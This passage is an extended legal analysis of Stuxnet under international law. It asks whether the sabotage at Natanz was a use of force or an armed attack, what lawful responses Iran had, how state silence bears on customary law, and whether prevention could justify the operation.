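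Stuxnet was probably not an armed attack, although the Court has said so little about what counts as one that another lawyer could reasonably disagree. The best argument that it was is that a foreign government deliberately destroyed about a tenth of the machines in one of Iran's most valued plants, which may be as serious as mining one frigate. But the mine could have killed the frigate's crew, and Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet.

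### Adding attacks together

A victim may also argue that a series of small attacks adds up to an armed attack, an idea sometimes called the pin-prick theory. According to NATO CCDCOE's manual, this requires convincing evidence that the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried out related incidents whose combined scale is large enough.

Roscini describes three main waves of Stuxnet between June 2009 and May 2010. They had the same target and shared much of their code, so they would be easy to link. But adding them together would barely help Iran show that Stuxnet was an armed attack, because the estimate of a thousand centrifuges already covers months of sabotage and nobody has found comparable losses from the later variants.

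Iran would have had to include other operations in its case, such as the rigged power supplies or the killings of its nuclear scientists. The scientists' deaths would greatly strengthen the case, but Iran would have needed proof that the same governments were behind them. Spying would not strengthen it. In Roscini's view, Flame, malware found in 2012 that collected data from Iranian officials' computers, can't count as force because it neither damaged nor disrupted anything.

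In Oil Platforms, the Court did not find an armed attack on the United States even when it considered the incidents cumulatively. The judgment leaves the theory open but shows that a list of incidents is not enough without evidence of who was responsible and how serious the incidents were together.

### What Iran could have done without force

Suppose Iran could have proved in 2010 that the United States was responsible. Its options would have been:

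| Iranian response | If Stuxnet was only a use of force | If it was also an armed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, complain to the Security Council, cut trade | Lawful | Lawful |
| Block an American government network for a time | Lawful as a countermeasure if Iran met the conditions | The same |
| Seize American-owned merchant ships | Disputed | Disputed, unless necessary and proportionate self-defence |
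| Wreck American machinery with code, or launch a missile | Unlawful on the prevailing view | Lawful only if necessary and proportionate |

Iran had few options left for retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts, because it had no diplomatic relations with the United States and did not recognise Israel. The United States could also veto any Security Council measures against itself. The International Court had heard the Oil Platforms case under a 1955 friendship treaty between Iran and the United States, which was still in force in 2010. But that treaty mostly concerned commerce and the treatment of each other's citizens, so it would have been hard to bring a claim about sabotaged centrifuges under it.

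Countermeasures would have allowed Iran to do more, but under strict conditions. Roscini sets out the rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. He applies them to the governments behind Stuxnet, but they would have bound Iran in the same way. Iran would have had to call on the responsible state to stop or make amends. Unless the matter was urgent, it would also have had to announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The measures had to be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they could not involve force.

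Under the Commission's rules, a state may also take countermeasures to obtain reparation, so Iran could have acted even after the sabotage ended. Most of the Tallinn experts, however, thought the right to take countermeasures ends when the wrongful act stops.

Joyner suggested on Arms Control Law that Iran could seize merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz that belonged to American or Israeli companies and keep them as reparation. He thought this would probably be a lawful countermeasure, though very unwise, but that closing the strait completely would have been disproportionate.

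The ship seizures are also doubtful as countermeasures. Many governments would regard boarding a foreign ship with armed sailors as force, and Iran could not easily reverse a seizure if it sold the cargo. American-owned ships also often sail under another country's flag, and a countermeasure against the United States does not excuse a wrong to that country, which would have done nothing to Iran.

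Temporarily disrupting an American government network would be easier to defend as a countermeasure, because Iran could end the disruption at once. Iran's later attacks on American banks were also temporary, but it denied them and so could hardly claim them as countermeasures. The attack on Saudi Aramco would be even harder to justify as one, because no evidence links Saudi Arabia to Stuxnet and the malware destroyed data.

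A few lawyers would allow limited force as a countermeasure. Judge Bruno Simma argued for this in Oil Platforms, and a minority of the Tallinn experts agreed with him. On their view, Iran might lawfully have damaged American equipment on a similar scale, as long as its response was not itself an armed attack. On the majority view, that response would have been unlawful, but a reader of Arms Control Law noted that the United States still could not lawfully have answered it with force, and Joyner agreed. Under a high threshold, both sides can therefore break the law without either gaining a right to escalate.

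### Could Iran have claimed self-defence?

Even if Stuxnet was an armed attack, under NATO CCDCOE's Tallinn Manual a forcible response must still be necessary, proportionate and prompt enough to count as defence. A state that discovers sabotage late and can't prove who did it will struggle to meet any of these conditions.

Under the necessity requirement, a victim may use force only if measures short of force would not be enough, judged by what it could reasonably have known. For example, the manual treats force as unlawful if firewalls reliably stop the attack. After June 2010, Iran could clean its computers, inspect its controllers and change how it let contractors into the plant.

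Iran could have argued that the danger continued. The experts compare malicious code that waits for certain conditions to a naval mine, and say that planting it can be an imminent armed attack if those conditions are likely to occur. Code waiting in a controller at Natanz might qualify. But Iranian engineers could delete the code once they had found it, so Iran would have needed evidence that the code's sponsors were preparing more sabotage and that better security would not stop it.

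Proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the attack. Iran could have used more force than its attackers had, or a different kind, if nothing less would have worked. But it is hard to think of a useful target. The worm contained everything needed for the sabotage, so bombing a command centre in the United States would not have stopped infected controllers at Natanz. Wrecking an American factory would have been punishment, which self-defence doesn't permit. The most plausible target would have been a site where the attackers were preparing another version, if Iran could have found one.

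The requirement of immediacy distinguishes self-defence from retaliation. The experts do not set a deadline, and they allow for the time a victim needs to identify its attacker and prepare a response. Iran would therefore not have lost its right to self-defence just because the worm was not discovered until months after the main losses in late 2009 and early 2010. But Sanger's account appeared in June 2012, more than two years after those losses, and a strike then would have looked like retaliation unless Iran could show that the campaign was continuing.

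Iran also needed reasonable grounds for identifying the attacker before it acted. In 2010 it had the code and strong suspicions. Schmitt told The Washington Times that attribution is easier than the public thinks for a state with advanced technical skills. Iran, however, had mistaken the attack for bad engineering. Even in 2013, Roscini thought the public evidence fell well below an acceptable standard of proof. Joyner answered that press reports had established American and Israeli responsibility fairly well, and that cyber operations might need a special standard.

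James Lewis argued in the same newspaper article that proof on the battlefield need not meet the standard of a court. That may help a commander under fire, but Iran had time to investigate. In Oil Platforms, the United States lost its claim of self-defence partly because its evidence was weak, which shows the risk of acting on such evidence.

Secrecy would also have made it harder for Iran to claim self-defence, because a state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Security Council, as CCDCOE's *Self defence* notes. Iran would have had to describe the attack and say who was responsible, after its president had said that it affected only a limited number of centrifuges. Even on the American view, then, Iran would have found it very hard to justify using force in 2010.

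### Did Stuxnet start an armed conflict?

Lawyers use separate tests for an armed attack and an armed conflict, although The Washington Times reported that an armed attack marks the start of an armed conflict, in which international humanitarian law applies.

The threshold for an armed conflict may be lower. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long held that one exists whenever a dispute between states leads their armed forces to intervene, however brief the fighting or few the casualties. Schmitt reports that some of the Tallinn experts thought hostilities had to be longer, wider or more intense to qualify, and that the group could not agree on how much damage was needed.

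Schmitt suggests that any cyber operation that counts as an attack under humanitarian law should be enough to start an armed conflict. The experts agreed that such attacks include operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects beyond a trivial degree. Stuxnet fits that description, so on Schmitt's approach it could have started an armed conflict without being an armed attack under Article 51. On the stricter view, breaking a thousand centrifuges without any fighting would probably not have been enough.

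If the law of armed conflict applied, the United States and Israel could lawfully attack only military objectives. They would have had to show that Natanz made an effective contribution to Iran's military action, even though Iran had no bomb and said the plant was for civilian power. That would have been hard, because the plant's military importance lay in what Iran might do with it later.

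## Whether the silence of states changed the law

States shape international law partly by how they react to one another. If they accept an act that seems illegal, lawyers may eventually conclude that the law permits it. Stuxnet apparently broke about a thousand centrifuges, yet almost no government discussed it in terms of the law on the use of force. In 2011 an American law professor suggested that states might be setting a higher threshold for treating cyberattacks as a use of force than for bombings.

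### How custom forms, and what secrecy does to it

Customary international law forms when states consistently act a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and practice without it creates no rule. Heads of state routinely send condolences after a disaster, for example, but none of them thinks the law obliges them to.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, and so does customary law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can affect how lawyers read a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning. A few powerful states therefore can't narrow the word "force" by themselves.

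The International Court of Justice held in its Nicaragua judgment that a state confirms a customary rule when it breaks the rule but claims to fall within an exception. A state that claims a new right may begin to change the rule if other states accept the claim. The sponsors of Stuxnet claimed neither an exception nor a new right. If the United States had announced in 2010 that wrecking machines with code was not force, Iran would have objected, other governments would have taken sides, and lawyers could have compared their arguments. Obama reportedly worried that others would use an American admission to justify their own attacks, which suggests that he wanted to avoid setting a precedent.

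*The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* (2015) is pessimistic about customary rules for cyber operations, since custom depends on a visible pattern of precedents. Governments can hide their legal views as well as their operations. *A Rule Book on the Shelf*, by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany (2018), reports that in 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, then the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. Other governments can't accept or reject criteria they haven't seen.

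The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law (*opinio juris*), but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

### Fidler's argument

In *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?*, Fidler (2011) first assessed the operation without considering how states reacted. He looked at the means used, the damage, its scale, and the operation's duration, purpose and circumstances. He thought the worm's precise targeting and the reported damage meant a lawyer could plausibly call Stuxnet a use of force, an armed attack and even an act of aggression.

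Fidler observed that when a state deliberately does serious physical damage in another country by conventional means, governments usually argue about the law in public, but after Stuxnet they didn't. Although Iran seldom misses a chance to embarrass the United States and Israel, it had not accused them of breaking the rules on force. China, Russia and India, which nobody suspected of involvement, were also quiet, as were developing countries vulnerable to the same kind of weapon. Fidler called this "a strange conspiracy of silence".

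International lawyers generally treat silence as acquiescence, so he inferred that states did not think Stuxnet had triggered the rules on force. He conceded that silence is hard to interpret and that governments may have had different reasons for it, but he thought consistent practice has legal effects whatever the reasons.

Fidler also saw a trend toward silence. When Russia proposed negotiating rules on information warfare in the late 1990s, governments at least disagreed openly about the threat and the remedy. In 2007 Estonia argued that it had suffered an armed attack, but Russia and Estonia's NATO allies rejected that description. After Stuxnet, even Iran, the victim, did not claim that an armed attack had occurred. Meanwhile, governments tolerated cyber espionage that could harm them more than some conventional acts they regarded as illegal threats or uses of force.

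Fidler concluded from this that states, especially the big cyber powers, were seeking higher thresholds for both force and armed attack so that they would have more room to use the new technology. He thought Stuxnet might lead to looser rules, although many people had expected it to lead to stricter ones.

Fidler was writing about a year after the worm's discovery and almost a year before Sanger's account, so a government that wanted to complain could not be sure whom to accuse. In January 2011, though, Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, warned that the worm could have caused another Chernobyl and called for an investigation. His warning shows that a government could be alarmed by Stuxnet without objecting in legal terms. It doesn't refute Fidler, whose point concerned the law on force.

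### Roscini's replies

Roscini considers Fidler's argument as part of a broader case for treating cyber operations leniently. In 1988 Romana Sadurska argued that states regard a threat of force as a lesser wrong than force itself, partly because it is less destructive, and that they tolerate some threats made for good reasons. One could say the same of code that slows a nuclear programme without killing anyone, especially if the alternative is an air strike. Roscini accepts that the law might develop in this direction but denies that it has. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful whenever the threatened force would be, so he thinks that Sadurska was wrong about threats and that the analogy doesn't support leniency towards cyber operations.

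Roscini replies to Fidler that Iran did protest, although its foreign minister spoke more than a year after Fidler's article appeared. A government acquiesces when it leaves another state's claim unchallenged. Roscini's best argument is therefore that silence could not amount to acquiescence, because no state had openly admitted responsibility for Stuxnet or offered a legal justification for it.

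Roscini then suggests several non-legal reasons for the silence. Many governments in the region were pleased that Iran's programme had slowed down. Reliable information about the damage and the culprits was scarce. Some states were conducting similar operations or hoped to. Diplomats were also busy with the Arab uprisings.

Some of these explanations are better than others. The uprisings might explain why states were silent in 2011, but they hardly explain the silence in the years that followed. The wish to conduct similar operations is close to Fidler's own explanation, since he also thought states wanted to keep their options open. However, a government can want the freedom to do something without believing it is lawful. By staying silent, it also avoids endorsing a loose rule that an enemy could later use against it.

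Both of the Commission's conditions count against reading most governments' silence as acceptance. Before June 2012 most governments knew too little about who was responsible to be in a good position to react. Afterwards they knew more, but Iran had suffered the damage, so the circumstances called for a legal response mainly from Iran.

### Iran's own words

Iran at first denied that the worm had done any damage, according to CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges*. But on 29 November 2010 Ahmadinejad said, in a statement that Albright and colleagues quote, "They succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges." In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, the general in charge of civil defence, told the state news agency that Iranian experts had traced Stuxnet to Texas and Israel. He called cyberattacks on Iran's industry "a hostile action against our country,"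 but hostility is not a legal category.

Foreign Minister Ali Akbar Salehi went further in a speech at the United Nations on 28 September 2012. Roscini describes it as an address to the Security Council, but Capital FM's *Iran demands UN action against killers of nuclear scientists* (2012) places it at a General Assembly meeting on nuclear terrorism. UN News' *UN officials call for stronger global measures to counter nuclear terrorism* (2012) confirms that such a meeting took place alongside the Assembly's annual session.

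Salehi said that Iran had been a victim of "nuclear terrorism", a term he applied to both the killing of its scientists and the sabotage of its plants. Without naming any country, he called on the Security Council to use its powers against "those states undertaking cyber attacks and sabotage" at peaceful nuclear sites.

He was also speaking as chair of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing countries. According to Ynetnews, he said on its behalf that any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities "constitutes a grave violation of international law" and of the principles of the UN Charter. Roscini presents these words as Iran's description of the cyberattack. But in the press account they restate the movement's general position on attacks, which doesn't mention computer code. The statement is still awkward for Fidler, because it shows many states insisting that nuclear plants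 deserve more legal protection than other targets.

The clearest reference to the law on force came in February 2013, in an article for The Christian Science Monitor's *View from Iran* by two members of Iran's UN mission, Alireza Miryousefi and Hossein Gharibi. They wrote that state-sponsored cyberattacks had damaged property in Iran and were "illegal from the point of view of recognized principles of international law". They quoted Article 2(4) in full and cited Stuxnet as an example of American indifference to the rules. They also noted reports that the Pentagon might treat a foreign cyberattack as an act of war, and asked how the United States could do to Iran what it would not accept itself.

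Miryousefi and Gharibi came very close to calling Stuxnet a use of force but did not do so. Their newspaper article is weaker evidence of a state's legal position than a formal complaint would be, even though Gharibi was the mission's legal specialist. They also weakened their case by asserting that Iran had never retaliated with cyberattacks, which the evidence about the attacks on American banks contradicts.

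A month later Iran's state broadcaster reported the Tallinn experts' finding. Press TV's *US, Israel cyber attacks on Iran act of force* (2013) also cited Saeed Mahmoudi, a professor of international law in Sweden, who thought the manual would give Iran a right to self-defence. His view overstated the manual, since its experts had disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. Iran's government did not follow the broadcast with a formal claim.

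In August 2020 the General Staff of Iran's armed forces published a declaration on international law in cyberspace. Just Security's *Iran Joins Discussions of Sovereignty and Non-Intervention in Cyberspace* argues that it can safely be read as the Iranian state's position, because the armed forces act under the supreme leader's command. Under the text, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Iran (2020)*, a cyber operation counts as force if it causes, or would probably cause, "material damage to property and/or persons in the widespread and grave manner". Iran reserves its right to self-defence if an operation against vital infrastructure is as grave as a conventional armed attack.

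Stuxnet would probably count as force under this test. It damaged property at a plant that Iran considers vital, and the test also includes probable damage, so it would cover the attack even if many of the rotors had survived. An opponent could reply that damage to "a limited number" of centrifuges, as Ahmadinejad put it, was neither widespread nor grave. Iran played down the damage for political reasons in 2010, which made its later legal case harder.

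Iran eventually raised Stuxnet in the Security Council. On 29 June 2021, in *Statement on Maintaining international peace and security in cyberspace*, its ambassador, Takht Ravanchi (2021), called Iran "one of the victims of cyberattacks, through the stuxnet malicious computer worm". He added that people believed the United States and Israel had built it. He also said that states could use cyberspace to commit aggression, use force, intervene or violate sovereignty, but he didn't say which of these Stuxnet was. As long as states had no agreed standards of proof, he dismissed accusations of cyberattacks as politically motivated, an objection that would also apply to Iran's accusation.

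No state appears to have formally called Stuxnet a use of force. Brazil's government wrote in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack violated the prohibition on the use of force.

### What governments say about cyber force

Governments have been much more willing to describe the rule in general terms. A few published their views as early as 2012, and many more have since about 2018. By 2025 the Council of Europe had counted statements from 35 states and two international organisations. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions that year, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

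Most of the positions below come from the texts collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Israel's comes from a December 2020 speech by Roy Schondorf, its deputy attorney general for international law.

| State | Physical harm that counts as force | Harm without physical damage |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Effects similar to those of conventional weapons | May count, depending on the attacker, the target and the depth of the intrusion |
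| Netherlands (2019) | The same scale and effects as conventional force | Very serious financial or economic harm may count |
| Australia (2020) | Serious or extensive damage, including damage the attacker should have expected | Harm to the functioning of infrastructure may count |
| Israel (2020) | Expected damage that would count if caused by conventional means | Open to reconsideration as practice develops |
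| Estonia (2021) | Serious damage, injury or death from an attack on critical infrastructure | Not addressed |
| Germany (2021) | Scale and effects comparable to those of conventional force | Not addressed directly |
| Italy (2021) | Damage, injury or death on a scale comparable to conventional force | Controversial, but interrupting essential services could justify it |
| United Kingdom (2021) | The same or similar effects as conventional force | Not addressed |
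| United States (2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | Not addressed |

These governments agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it does the damage a conventional weapon would do. They disagree about operations that cause no physical damage. France says that penetrating military systems to weaken its defences could count as force, while the Dutch government says only that it can't rule out treating severe economic harm as force. Italy reasons that societies now depend so heavily on computers that an attacker can cut off essential services without damaging anything. All three might treat more operations as force than a test based only on physical damage would.

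The American and Israeli positions matter most to Fidler's theory because these two governments supposedly benefited from the silence. In 2020 the Pentagon took much the same position as Koh had in 2012, explaining that its lawyers ask whether the damage would count as a use of force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Schondorf made a similar comparison, giving the example of hacking a railway's controls to make trains collide. Both of Stuxnet's reported sponsors have therefore publicly endorsed a test that Stuxnet would probably meet, and neither has asked for a higher threshold for code.

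China and Russia have said less about where the threshold for a use of force lies. Both accept that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but China has urged caution in applying the law on force there, for fear of turning cyberspace into a battlefield. Russia has long wanted a new treaty. Digital Watch reports that at a UN working group both countries, together with Cuba and Pakistan, called for new legal instruments, while Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom said that existing law was enough. Huang Zhixiong, a Chinese scholar at Wuhan University, has criticised the Tallinn rules for setting the threshold too low, but he was not speaking for his government.

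Two regional texts from 2024 make the agreement less dependent on individual Western governments. According to Digital Watch, the African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a common position on 29 January that includes a section on the threat or use of force. The European Union followed with a declaration in November. Both texts compare an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force. According to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, the Union states that its views may develop with technology and further discussion, and it encourages its members to publish their own.

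Despite this broad agreement, governments can still disagree about particular cases. They use words such as "significant", "serious" and "extensive", and several say they will judge each case on its facts. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could accept the test and then say that a particular loss was too small to meet it. Brazil cited the lack of precedents as a reason for caution in comparing code with conventional force, and asked for a multilateral text defining which cyberattacks count.

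### How states handled later incidents

Efrony and Shany examined whether governments used the Tallinn rules in practice, studying eleven cases involving cyber operations from the years after the first manual appeared in 2013. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They also thought a growing need to respond to cyberattacks together might make governments more favourable to the rules.

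After the bank attacks, for example, the United States sought help from other governments, and prosecutors later charged the seven Iranians. Efrony and Shany quote a prosecutor who said that these were "no ordinary crimes, but calculated attacks" by groups with ties to the Revolutionary Guards. American officials linked the operation to part of the Iranian state but dealt with it through criminal law. A criminal charge lets a government name the attackers and impose some consequences on them without saying whether another state has used force or explaining why it isn't responding with force.

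The attacks on the banks are poor evidence about Stuxnet, however, because flooding a website with traffic does no physical damage. Clear cases of physical damage have been rare. Ukraine and Russia were already in an armed conflict when Industroyer struck Kyiv, so Ukraine had little to gain by arguing that the malware alone was a use of force. Triton is not known to have physically damaged the Saudi plant. Governments have therefore had few occasions to show how they would classify another attack like the one on Natanz.

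Efrony and Shany's doubts are less warranted than they were in 2018. Many more governments have since stated their views, and most have adopted the manual's comparison of scale and effects, although they have been more willing to state a rule than to accuse anyone of breaking it.

### Whether the threshold has moved

Fidler's inference that states were raising the threshold for code was reasonable given what was public in 2011, but later statements count heavily against it. In their published positions, states apply the same standard to cyber operations and bombs, without requiring more damage from code. The legal threshold has probably not moved for physical damage on the scale reported at Natanz.

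If the threshold is changing for operations that cause no physical damage, it is getting lower. France, the Netherlands and Italy have all left open the possibility that such operations are a use of force. This has not yet created a new customary rule, because other governments have not taken a position and no victim of such an operation has claimed that it was a use of force, as CCDCOE noted in 2021.

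Fidler was right that silence gives states more freedom in practice. A government planning another Stuxnet could reasonably expect its victim to hesitate and other governments to avoid the word "force". But a victim can decline to invoke a rule for political reasons without accepting that the act was legal.

The evidence for a higher threshold would be stronger if a government had admitted to breaking another state's machinery with code, argued that this was not force, and persuaded other states to agree. Neither the United States nor Israel has made that argument about Stuxnet.

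## Whether prevention could justify it

The Tallinn experts called Stuxnet a use of force without deciding whether its sponsors had a legal justification. Neither government has offered one, so lawyers have had to work out what it could be. The possibilities are self-defence, countermeasures against Iran's own breaches of the law, and the Security Council's resolutions. Even if none of these made the sabotage lawful, it might still have been morally better than the air strikes it was partly meant to prevent.

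### Preemptive or preventive

A preemptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack removes a capability that might become dangerous later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Governments prefer to call their attacks preemptive. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, which Schmitt quotes, the Bush administration argued that enemies could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. It called action against such threats "preemptive" even when nobody knew when or where an attack would come.

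Iran was a long way from an attack when Stuxnet was in use. In a November 2007 estimate, completed while attackers were using the earliest known version of the worm, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007. They thought Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons and would probably be able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015.

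The inspectors' figures also show that Stuxnet was preventive in any ordinary sense of the word. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, and Iran was enriching it to roughly 3.5 per cent. The 839 kilograms that Natanz had produced by November 2008 therefore contained about 20 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms, in highly enriched form, as its yardstick for a first bomb. The total passed that mark in 2009 and reached about 74 kilograms by October 2010, which might have been enough for two bombs after losses. But Iran would first have had to enrich the material much further, probably in full view of the inspectors, then turn it into metal and build a warhead.

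### The case for self-defence

A lawyer defending the operation under Article 51 would have to establish five things:

1. Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon.
2. It would use the weapon against Israel or another state.
3. That attack was imminent, or sabotage was the last real chance to stop it.
4. Nothing milder than force would have worked.
5. The damage was proportionate to the danger.

The right of self-defence would have belonged mainly to Israel, the likelier target. The United States could have helped as an act of collective self-defence, but the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that the victim must first declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on Iran (2026), the state using force "unequivocally" bears the burden of giving the Security Council a compelling justification. No state reported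 Stuxnet to the Council. In Nicaragua, the Court thought that failure to report could suggest that a government did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence, though a state acting covertly also has an obvious reason not to report, since doing so would reveal its role.

The evidence on whether Iran was seeking a bomb is mixed. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The plant was too small to be much use for fuelling power stations. Two years later the IAEA described signs of an organised weapons programme before the end of 2003 and said that some of the work might have continued. It's reasonable to conclude that Iran wanted at least to be able to build a bomb, but American intelligence agencies thought in 2007 that it had not decided to build one.

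There is much less evidence that Iran would have used a bomb. Ahmadinejad had called for the end of the Israeli state, and Iran armed groups that fought Israel. Israel is also small enough that a few warheads could destroy it, so its leaders had good reason to take threats seriously. But Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons too. An Iranian government that attacked it would have risked its own destruction, and a hostile speech is poor evidence that the government had decided to take that risk.

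### From the Caroline to the last window

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some scholars, including Ian Brownlie and Yoram Dinstein, take this to exclude self-defence against an attack that has not begun. Schmitt says that the great weight of informed opinion accepts a right of anticipatory self-defence when an attack is imminent. Those who accept this right disagree about what "imminent" means.

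The classic definition of necessity in self-defence comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote that the necessity must be "instant, overwhelming," and leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." He was writing about an attack in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule.

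Stuxnet clearly fails this test. Its planners had years to deliberate and spent them testing the code on Libya's old centrifuges. They also chose a weapon that took months to wear out centrifuge rotors, which shows that they did not expect a nuclear strike within days.

The Tallinn experts adopted a looser test, now known as the "last window of opportunity", which Schmitt had proposed in 2003. He reasoned that if a terrorist group or a hostile state can strike without warning, a government that waits until the attack is about to begin may have no chance to defend itself. Cyberattacks strengthen this argument because the damage may come milliseconds after the decision to launch one. Under this test, a state may act early if its adversary has or is about to acquire the capability to attack, has formed the intent to do so, and the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively.

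Natanz doesn't fit this test either. In 2007 Iran was years from a weapon, so it is hard to describe it as on the verge of having one. The argument that the window for action was closing is stronger. Israeli officials later warned of a "zone of immunity", which Iran would reach once it had moved enough of its enrichment under the mountain at Fordow to make Israeli bombs largely ineffective. But that warning came after the main attacks, and it concerned the time left for bombing, not for a cyber attack. The most serious problem is the lack of settled intent. Schmitt writes that self-defence does not let a state preventively remove another's capabilities "until the intent to use them has solidified", and that general hostility is not enough. The experts' test is therefore lenient about timing but doesn't permit preventive attacks, even though the commentary on Stuxnet mentions anticipatory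 self-defence as a possible justification.

A government in Israel's position might answer that it can't observe intent, and that it may learn of a decision to use nuclear weapons only when they explode. This is what makes prevention attractive. But accepting this argument would remove the requirement of intent and allow any state that fears a rival's weapons to attack them. Roscini rejects the argument because he thinks neither making nor acquiring nuclear weapons is in itself an armed attack, and that the right of self-defence would arise only if Iran got the weapons and used them or was about to. He also objects that the phrase "imminent threat of an armed attack", which Harold Koh had used in his 2012 speech, is ambiguous, since a threat can be imminent when the attack is not. Roscini finds no basis in law for treating the two as the same.

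His view is supported by the Court, which held in 1986 that international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself unless the state has agreed to a limit. If the law did not distinguish between having a weapon and attacking with it, every nuclear state would be a lawful target for its enemies.

The last window test is also less well established than the Tallinn Manual suggests. After Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Schmitt wrote of a "sea change" in the law on anticipatory self-defence. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) replies that at most four states have explicitly called the test lawful, while 120 have called it unlawful. The article quotes a joint statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, which is weaker evidence than 120 separate legal opinions would be, but four states are very few to base a change in customary law on.

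Schmitt himself doesn't use the test to excuse every attack on a nuclear programme. An article he co-wrote, quoted in the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (February 2026), said that an American strike over Iran's "damaged nuclear program" would violate international law "(once again)". If a strike in 2026 would have been unlawful on those grounds, Stuxnet is even harder to defend, because in 2007 Iran had enriched far less uranium, and to a much lower level.

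### A war already under way?

A lawyer can avoid having to show that an armed attack is imminent by arguing that one has already happened. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made this argument in April 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, he cited decades of Iranian aggression, including attacks on American forces by militias allied with Iran and Iran's missile strikes on Israel in 2024. In his view, the new war was the latest round of an ongoing conflict.

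Someone could have made a similar argument about Stuxnet. Iran armed Hezbollah, which fought a war with Israel in 2006, and American commanders accused Iran of supplying the bombs that killed their soldiers in Iraq. But Iran had not yet struck Israel directly, and under the Nicaragua judgment, giving weapons to an armed group is not an armed attack by the supplier. Sabotage at Natanz would also have been an odd response, because breaking centrifuges does not stop rockets from Lebanon or roadside bombs in Baghdad.

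A reply to Rubinstein in Just Security calls the claim of a continuing armed conflict a red herring, because his government had not shown that Iran committed an armed attack on Israel or the United States. The reply may dismiss the claim too quickly in Israel's case, given the missile attacks of 2024. But it is right that an old conflict doesn't give a state standing permission to use force, since each new use must still be necessary for defense.

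Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* describes another argument, made by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, that Washington faced an imminent threat because an Israeli attack was coming and Tehran would probably respond by hitting American bases. Stuxnet had a similar background. The attack that worried Washington most in 2008 was an Israeli one, and the joint programme was partly meant to prevent it. Preventing an Israeli strike may have been good policy, but it isn't self-defence against Iran. If the strike would have been unlawful, an Iranian response could have been lawful self-defence, and a state has no right to defend itself against lawful self-defence.

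### Was it necessary and proportionate?

The United States and Israel had not run out of other options. The Security Council had only begun imposing sanctions in December 2006, so the operation started before anyone could know whether they would work. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. That set its programme back far more than Stuxnet, which probably delayed it by weeks or a few months. Planners in 2007 couldn't have foreseen that agreement, and they might say that sabotage was meant to buy time for one. But the legal test is whether force was the only adequate means of defence, not whether it helped bargaining. Roscini adds that the operation may even have hampered the talks under way when the worm was discovered.

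Proportionality is the easiest part of the case to make. The worm damaged replaceable machines, did not damage other factories and is not known to have hurt anyone, so the harm was tiny compared with that of using a nuclear weapon. But the small effect also makes the sabotage harder to justify, because force in self-defence must be capable of averting the attack, and a few months' delay would not have done that unless some other measure then stopped the programme.

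The self-defence case therefore fails at several points. The shortage of evidence about Iran's intent would be enough to defeat it, even on the Tallinn experts' generous reading.

### Sabotage as a countermeasure

A countermeasure requires that Iran had already broken an obligation and that the state taking the countermeasure was the injured one, but it doesn't require an armed attack. Roscini examines three possible breaches.

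| Alleged breach by Iran | Was it established? | Who was injured, on Roscini's view |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons, contrary to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | No | No state |
| Breaking its safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Disputed by Roscini, but the agency's board found non-compliance in 2005 | The IAEA |
| Continuing to enrich after the Security Council told it to stop | Yes | No state in particular |

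The NPT forbids Iran to "manufacture" nuclear weapons. Some lawyers argue that this covers only designing and building warheads, and Roscini saw no evidence that Iran had done that. Enrichment for peaceful purposes does not breach the treaty.

The argument about injury depends on the International Law Commission's rules. When a state breaches an obligation it owes to a group of states, another member counts as injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other members. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of such a radical change. Each party gives up a weapon only because the others do, so a breach by one removes the others' reason to comply. Roscini doubts that the NPT works this way, because it allows five states, including the United States, to keep their nuclear weapons. The United States never promised not to have nuclear weapons,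 so an Iranian bomb would not release it from such a promise.

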